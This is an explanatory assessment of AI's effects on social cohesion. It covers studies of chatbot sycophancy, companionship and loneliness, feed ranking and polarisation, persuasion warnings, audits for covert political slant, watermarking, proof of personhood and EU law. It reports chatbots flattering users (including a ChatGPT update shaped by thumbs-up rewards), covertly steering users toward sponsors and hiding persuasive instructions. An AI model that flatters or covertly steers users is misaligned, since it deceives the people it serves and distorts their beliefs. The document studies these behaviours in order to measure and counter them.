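Most studies test models through the interfaces that developers use, which may give too favourable a picture of how the models behave in consumer apps. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave the same quarrels to four chatbots through both the developer interface and the consumer app. The apps were generally more sycophantic, but on one measure DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the developer interface. Given each side of the same quarrel in turn, it told both people they were not at fault in 82% of cases through the developer interface and 43% in the app.

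Tests can also misclassify good manners as sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote human replies to begin by showing that the writer had listened. The usual indicators of sycophancy then flagged almost every reply as validating or more positive. A good mediator also acknowledges people's feelings before disagreeing with them, so an assessor should check whether the chatbot goes on to state the disagreement.

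### Why developers have a reason to keep it

Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. This gives developers a commercial reason to keep sycophancy, since a company that makes its chatbot more critical may lose users to a rival. Training can also make a model sycophantic without anyone intending it. If developers reward a model for answers that users like, and users like being told they are right, the model will learn to tell them so.

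Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered people too much. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training the update. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

But developers' incentive to make chatbots more flattering has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy across 102 other models, and participants rated their more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt understood. These results are compatible if people like agreement up to a point and ordinary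 chatbots are already near that point. Developers would then have little commercial reason to add flattery or to remove what is already there.

Developers can choose to reduce sycophancy. Anthropic trained newer models on invented conversations in which users push back, and in difficult tests Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in conversations about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Other changes to the model may have contributed to the drop.

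### Companionship and loneliness

*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) summarises research which found that people with fewer social ties offline were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and that this use was associated with lower well-being. These findings don't show that chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people may be more likely to start using them. Suppose 200 of a town's 1,000 residents are lonely, and 30% of them start using a companion chatbot, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 43% of users are lonely, compared with 16% of non-users, even if the chatbot has no effect on loneliness.

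Following people over time helps, but doesn't rule out other causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with other people. But someone drifting away from friends for another reason, such as a divorce, might show the same pattern.

The best-known randomised trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season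 or the holidays could explain both changes.

People who used voice were less lonely than those who typed, and people assigned personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own, but the differences were only a few hundredths of a point on a four-point loneliness scale. These comparisons do not rest on random assignment alone, because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. That time depended on the group, since people who used voice spent longer than those who typed.

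In the trial's most worrying result, heavier users ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to spend with it, so selection could again explain this result.

A companion chatbot's effect probably depends heavily on what it replaces. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, texting a randomly assigned person every day helped more than texting a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. A chatbot could therefore help someone who would otherwise be alone but still be a poor substitute for a friend.

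### Newer trials

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Afterwards, users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to the sycophantic chatbot making users feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, so that human company compared less favourably. The study used problems chosen because uncritical support could do harm, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

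Many developers now let chatbots remember their users. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether personalisation strengthens attachment, using 992 people who asked for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a survey, and a third had no personal information. People felt closer to all three as the days passed, and personalisation made no detectable difference to this increase.

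After the five days, people who had used the chatbot with memory or the one with no personal information were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. Comfort did not fall among those whose chatbot had a survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a survey seems more like a machine, so people are less inclined to treat it as a substitute for a friend. That explanation is a guess, and because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether chatbots caused the fall.

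*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial in which 625 regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the trial tests whether ordinary use reduces contact with other people.

The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, and reported more frequent contact in person (0.18). Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Time spent working, mood and general well-being did not change significantly. The average difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant either, although the abstract reports an increase and the gap between the groups grew significantly over the two weeks.

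The estimate of 0.10 standard deviations is imprecise, because the researchers planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3. Dropout before the final survey was also uneven, at 14% in the two-week group and 26% in the one-day group, which could bias the comparison. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for giving up AI, while the others could earn less than $6. Participants knew what they had given up, and some may have made a point of seeing friends because they were in a study about life without AI. The reduction in loneliness persisted two weeks later, but by then about 30% of the original participants were missing.

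If the result holds up, people outside the trial may benefit too. A person who asks a colleague for help also gives that colleague some company, though the colleague may find it an unwelcome interruption. Zhao and colleagues surveyed only the people who gave up AI, so the trial did not measure the effects on those they turned to for help.

### Hostility between political camps

A sycophantic chatbot could feed political hostility by telling each side that it is right, but the evidence for this is limited. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study of four polarised issues in which standard chatbots did not change people's attitudes, although chatbots with special instructions sometimes did.

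AI can affect hostility more directly through social media, where it ranks the posts people see. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) tested this with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hatred of the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and up in others'.

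People who saw fewer of the posts rated the other party about two points warmer on the 100-point feeling thermometer than a control group did, and people who saw more rated it about two points colder. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. The researchers compare this shift to about three years of change in the United States, but it is only about a tenth of a standard deviation if ratings have a standard deviation of 20. The effect might level off or fade, rather than keep growing, as people spend longer with the altered feed.

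The previous experiment shows that ranking can change hostility, but it doesn't show that X's own ranking does. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users in 2023 to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction on some issues, including the war in Ukraine. Switching it off did not have the opposite effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had discovered through it. Neither change had a significant effect on affective polarisation.

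The two results can both be right, because Piccardi and colleagues targeted the most hostile posts, while switching between feeds changes many things at once, some of which may offset one another. Switching feeds on X changed users' opinions but not their hostility, so an assessor who measured only hostility would have wrongly concluded that the algorithm had no political effect. X has changed its algorithm since 2023, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment to learn what the current one does.

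AI can also help opponents talk to each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired people who disagreed about gun control for an online conversation. In some pairs, a language model suggested more considerate ways for one person to phrase a message before sending it. This improved the quality of the conversation and made people more willing to let their opponents have a say, without changing their views on gun policy. That is good for cohesion, but the researchers had recruited the participants, and the people most hostile to the other side may be the least likely to start such a conversation or accept an AI's suggestions.

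### From individual effects to social cohesion

Many studies discuss how AI affects social cohesion, but most don't measure it. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, 768 of them on well-being, and found that social cohesion had become the most common well-being topic. But 64% of the studies on cohesion were conceptual, and the review lists empirical evidence and long-term effects on relationships among the main gaps in the research.

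About half of those studies (51%) were mainly negative. This figure reflects what researchers concluded or expected, so it doesn't mean there is a 51% chance of harm. The review also counts surveillance, misinformation and concentration of power as matters of cohesion, so its category is much wider than trust and contact between people. Its main search ended in December 2024, so it misses most of the trials described here.

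Time-use surveys could show whether the effect Zhao and colleagues found exists on a larger scale. If AI displaces human contact, the time frequent users report spending with other people should gradually fall relative to that of similar people who use AI less. The fall should be greatest in activities where people used to ask each other for help, such as homework or repairs. The trial's daily questionnaires are the closest data so far, but they cover only two weeks and only people who agreed to give up AI for money.

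Trust surveys go back further, but trust was falling long before chatbots were widely used. In the General Social Survey, the share of Americans who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. The surveys are also too small to detect a modest effect. If half of all adults used chatbots and this lowered trust among them by two percentage points, the national figure would fall by one point. Detecting a one-point change reliably would take about 36,000 people in each wave of the survey, by Lehr's rule. A survey of 3,000 people can reliably detect only changes of about 3.5 points or more.

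Researchers could also compare places that adopted AI early with places that adopted it late. Luna Carmeno and colleagues cite a comparison of 137 countries in which greater adoption of AI was associated with lower well-being, possibly because of worries about jobs and privacy. But that comparison measured well-being rather than cohesion, and countries that adopt AI quickly differ from the rest in many other ways. Comparing towns within one country, before and after adoption, would remove some of those differences. However, early-adopting towns probably have more young professionals, who move house often and may know fewer of their neighbours regardless of AI.

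A randomised roll-out would avoid this problem. A government that planned to offer residents free access to an AI assistant could choose by lot which towns got it first, then survey trust, hostility and time with others in all the towns a year later. Researchers should interview people who never use the assistant as well as those who do. A retired plumber who doesn't use AI still loses some company if his neighbours ask it for help instead of him, and a study of chatbot users alone would leave him out.

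## Choosing countermeasures and testing them

Before asking whether a countermeasure works, an assessor should ask which effects it could address. A warning on a chatbot's screen may help someone who is talking to a persuasive chatbot, but it would do nothing for the retired plumber, who doesn't use chatbots. It also doesn't reveal a slant that the company keeps secret, and it won't bring questions back to a public forum.

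### Warnings about persuasion

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, by Orchinik and Rand, reports two experiments in which a short warning roughly halved persuasion by a chatbot. Some of the 3,208 American participants read that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. Participants then talked to a chatbot that usually argued against their view on housing or another political issue. The warning reduced persuasion by about two points on a 100-point scale, and the interval for the percentage reduction is 37% to 60%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable further difference.

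Telling people only that they are talking to an AI doesn't make it less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that promoted a policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When the label also disclosed the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The plain label probably failed because at least 98% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it.

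Warnings are less effective against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, a banner saying that the chatbot was sycophantic slightly lowered people's trust in it but had little effect on how far they followed its advice. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a warning tested on political arguments will also protect someone asking a chatbot for advice about a quarrel.

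### What distrust could cost

A chatbot that people distrust may also fail to correct their mistakes. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They told it to persuade participants of the economists' view without making anything up. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. This warning included true facts about the political donations of OpenAI's chief executive and a real photograph of him with a politician from the other side. It reduced how far participants moved toward the economists' view by 28%, and the share who gave up their misconception entirely fell from 34% to 22%.

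Any party could campaign with such a message, and its own supporters would learn less from an accurate chatbot. A neutral notice that AI systems may have biases had no detectable effect, which suggests that people can hear a general caution without dismissing accurate information. But Orchinik and Rand's caution, also general, halved persuasion. The two warnings were worded differently and preceded different kinds of conversation, so the experiments can't show whether any warning makes people more discerning.

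Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but trust ratings also can't show whether a warning does more good than harm. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The user ends up with 72 true beliefs and 16 false ones. If a warning lowers both acceptance rates by 30 percentage points, the user ends up with 48 true beliefs and 10 false ones, so the warning has prevented six false beliefs but also 24 true ones.

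A fair test of a warning would give it before conversations with an accurate chatbot and with a misleading one, and compare what people believe afterwards. It should also follow people beyond a single session. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a paper on teaching people to resist AI's distortions, notes that the effect of similar training against misinformation weakens after about 13 days without a reminder.

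### Continuous audits for covert steering

Most users won't notice when a company secretly steers them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), fewer than one in four people reported any bias when a chatbot steered them towards sponsored products. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate. Their argument is reassuring about occasional asides, but less so about slanted answers to people who have asked about the subject.

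Outsiders can look for such a slant by asking a chatbot the same questions every day or week and saving the answers. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, recommend this over one-off audits. Their system, AI Watchman, recorded GPT-5 refusing more prompts about abortion in September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication. The refusal rate returned to normal a week later. They acknowledge that such data can't prove why an answer changed.

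Changes of this kind seem to be common. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. Three services changed during the month with little or no sign in the interface. For example, Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral about all four administrations in the study on five days in September, then returned to normal, and nobody outside Anthropic knows why. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) also concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive, after checking 189 developer services every hour for more than four months. An auditor will therefore find many changes, most of them probably harmless, and has to pick out the political ones.

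### A worked example of a false-alarm rate

Suppose an auditor has a chatbot score 40 policies every day, half from each party, on the same scale from −5 to +5. The auditor reverses the sign for one party's policies and takes the average, so a rise means that the chatbot has become kinder to the other party. Even if nothing changes, the average will vary a little from day to day, say with a standard deviation of 0.1. (Vasilyev's data for Claude and Gemini imply about 0.06 if the errors on different policies are independent, so 0.1 leaves some room for shared errors.)

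The auditor raises an alarm when the average is more than three standard deviations, or 0.3 points, from its usual level. Chance alone causes false alarms on 0.27% of days, or about once a year. If someone changes the chatbot so that the average shifts by 0.3, the auditor has a 50% chance of catching it each day and takes two days on average. A shift of 0.1 takes about 44 days on average.

Averaging over a week reduces the standard deviation to 0.1/√7, or about 0.04. With the alarm again at three standard deviations, the auditor catches the shift of 0.1 in about three weeks and has a false alarm only once in seven years. But a large shift takes a week to show up instead of a day or two. The calculation assumes that errors on different days are independent.

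False alarms increase with the number of topics tracked. An auditor who tracks 20 topics daily and sets the alarm at three standard deviations will have a false alarm about every 18 days. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, there would be about one a day.

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) used that 5% threshold in a test that compares the meaning of whole answers. The test pools old and new answers, shuffles them into two groups many times, and counts how often a random split produces a difference as large as the real one. It caught 444 of 454 altered chatbots and wrongly flagged 5 of 196 unaltered ones. But many of the alterations were blunt, such as telling the model it was a Christian, and the test is so sensitive that even a typing error in a model's instructions can trigger it.

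An audit that asks every question as the same anonymous user can miss changes in how a model adapts to users' politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which invented users revealed randomly assigned political views before asking a question. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Grok's average position stayed flat, so a single bias score would have missed this change. Auditors also need to compare each week's answers with both last week's and a fixed baseline, because drift can be slow. *Changing Tunes* found a small rightward drift in three companies' models over 36 weeks.

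A developer could test the auditors by secretly slanting a copy of its chatbot on randomly chosen days and seeing which days they flag. Even good monitoring detects only changes, so someone still has to check whether the chatbot was slanted from the start.

### Marking AI-made content

A provenance record is a signed note attached to a file that says which camera or program made it and what edits followed. The main standard is C2PA. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern hidden in the content itself. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI uses both.

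Provenance records are easy to lose because screenshots and many websites remove them. When the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. Records can also be false. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' signing certificates after a photographer got a camera to sign an image it had not taken.

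Watermarks survive copying better, but rewriting a text weakens its watermark. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model favours words from one half. A person writing 200 words would use about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of seven. A marked text might contain 140, which almost never happens by chance. If someone rewrites half of that text, the count falls to about 120. A council that treated 120 as proof of AI would wrongly accuse roughly one in 350 genuine writers.

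People who run a downloadable model on their own computer can leave out the watermark, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a recording is genuine. Viewers who get used to labels may also trust unlabelled fakes more. Researchers should test for this by showing people a mix of labelled fakes, unlabelled fakes and genuine recordings, and measuring how much they believe each. Marking may be most useful for genuine recordings, since a signed video of a politician is harder to dismiss as AI-generated.

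### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Proof of personhood is meant to stop a swarm of fake supporters who write ordinary posts, which neither of these methods would do. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who hasn't already registered, by looking at an identity document or, as the company World does, by scanning their irises. The issuer then gives the person a digital credential. With suitable cryptography, the credential reveals to a website only that it is valid and hasn't been used there before, so the site can limit each person to one account without getting their name.

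The credential doesn't show who wrote a post, because its holder can let an AI use the account. People can also sell their credentials, and a black market for those issued by World appeared in China in 2023. Still, an attacker who wants 1,000 accounts would have to pay 1,000 people, which is far harder than running a program 1,000 times.

How much anonymity users lose depends on who issues the credentials. If the issuer keeps records that link credentials to accounts, a government or a hacker could use them to identify a whistleblower. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting iris data. Some people have no identity documents, and others won't risk a scan even if the cryptography is sound. A trial should therefore randomly select some online forums to require credentials, and count both the genuine members who leave and the fake accounts that testers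 manage to open.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers influence in several places, and its dates have moved. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Duty | Applies from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful manipulation | February 2025 | Conduct towards a person or group |
| Telling users they are talking to AI | 2 August 2026 | Single conversations |
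| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) | Single items |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Whole populations |
| High-risk rules, including for systems meant to influence votes | 2 December 2027 | Design and oversight of each system |

The ban on manipulation covers only AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that swayed a tenth of a percent of voters might change an election without doing any user harm that a court would recognise. The duty to identify chatbots covers every conversation, but it requires the kind of label that had no effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

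The AI Act's duty on systemic risk comes closest to addressing the population effects in this assessment. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address risks from harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The Yicai article adds that the EU's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines and order a model off the market.

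*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still meet the legal duty. Signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which the code describes as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. They must also look for other risks, and ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, lists harm to democratic processes among the examples. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must decide whether each risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, reduce it until it is.

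This leaves the company to choose how much influence is acceptable. Unintended effects, such as a chatbot giving a whole town the same wrong information by mistake, would count only if the company chose to list them among the other risks. The AI Office could ask companies to report how many people discuss elections with their chatbots, along with the results of persuasion tests.

### What developers require of themselves

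OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out rules for its models, ruled out using them for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style so that models rely more on judgement. This may well work better in unforeseen cases, but a broad value is harder for outsiders to check than a specific rule. One way to check for human agency would be to ask people, a month after ChatGPT helped them with a political decision, whether they can still give their own reasons for it.

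Developers' own tests for political slant examine individual answers. Timoneda describes how OpenAI writes each of about 500 questions with five slants. Anthropic asks Claude to argue opposing positions and compares the answers, and this testing matters most around elections. Neither company's test varies who the user is. Anthropic also counts conversations about elections, but these counts measure only how many conversations a slant could affect.

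A good result for one release may not hold for the next. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured how evenly models treat the two sides of divisive issues. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.2 43.0%, and GPT-5.5 57.2%. Developers should repeat such tests at every release and let outsiders run them too.

### Remedies for convergence and dependence

Asking a second chatbot protects against the first one's errors only if the second doesn't make the same ones. In Vasilyev's data, two different configurations disagreed about whether a presidential action was good or bad in 4.3% of comparisons. Suppose two chatbots each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second will be right on 80% of the questions the first gets wrong. If both are wrong on the same 15% of questions, that share falls to 25%. A town that wants a second opinion should measure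 how much the two models' errors overlap, using questions with known answers, before paying for another model.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. So far, there is only weak evidence that such designs protect people against manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), a small experiment, neither advance training nor prompts to stop and think made people more aware of manipulative tactics. Warnings at the moment of manipulation did reduce how often people complied, but the paper reports this only for warnings without a prompt to think. Councils could run a simpler test by having randomly chosen members write down their own judgement before reading the software's recommendation. If the design works, these members' first judgements should vary more than those of the other members, and they should reject more of the software's wrong recommendations without rejecting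 more of its right ones.

Neither remedy adds to public knowledge. To add to it, a chatbot could offer to turn a solved problem into a public post, if the user agrees and an expert checks it, or AI companies could fund the forums and reference works their models learn from. Unlike limiting the accuracy of AI, these measures would not withhold good advice from anyone. Researchers could randomly choose which topics get this support, then measure how quickly correct answers to new problems become public.

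### Whether regulating influence threatens free expression

Political speech ordinarily aims to change minds, and opponents of regulation fear that a law against AI influence would let officials decide whose persuasion is legitimate. A rule that makes companies nervous may also harm listeners by leading chatbots to refuse political questions. American courts have taken such worries seriously. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it also restricted parody and other protected speech.

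Supporters of regulation reply that companies already decide what their chatbots will say about politics. Timoneda points out that whoever makes these choices controls a form of political speech that can change without notice and has no external check. On this view, leaving chatbots unregulated protects the company's freedom more than the user's. Metaxa and Engler accept that free expression, safety, neutrality and accuracy can conflict, and that every rule has some drawback.

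The objection is strongest against rules that limit influence itself, because researchers don't agree on where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. It is weaker against rules that require companies to disclose hidden instructions or give auditors access, because these don't block any arguments. But disclosure has drawbacks too. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions also thought worse of the campaign behind it and favoured harsher penalties. A health ministry using a chatbot to encourage vaccination could face the same reaction, even if everything the chatbot said was true.

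Regulators can test whether they apply a rule evenly. They could write pairs of invented cases that differ only in which party benefits, and show each official only one case from each pair. If officials call the same technique manipulation more often when it helps one side, the rule is restricting a viewpoint, even if its wording is neutral.
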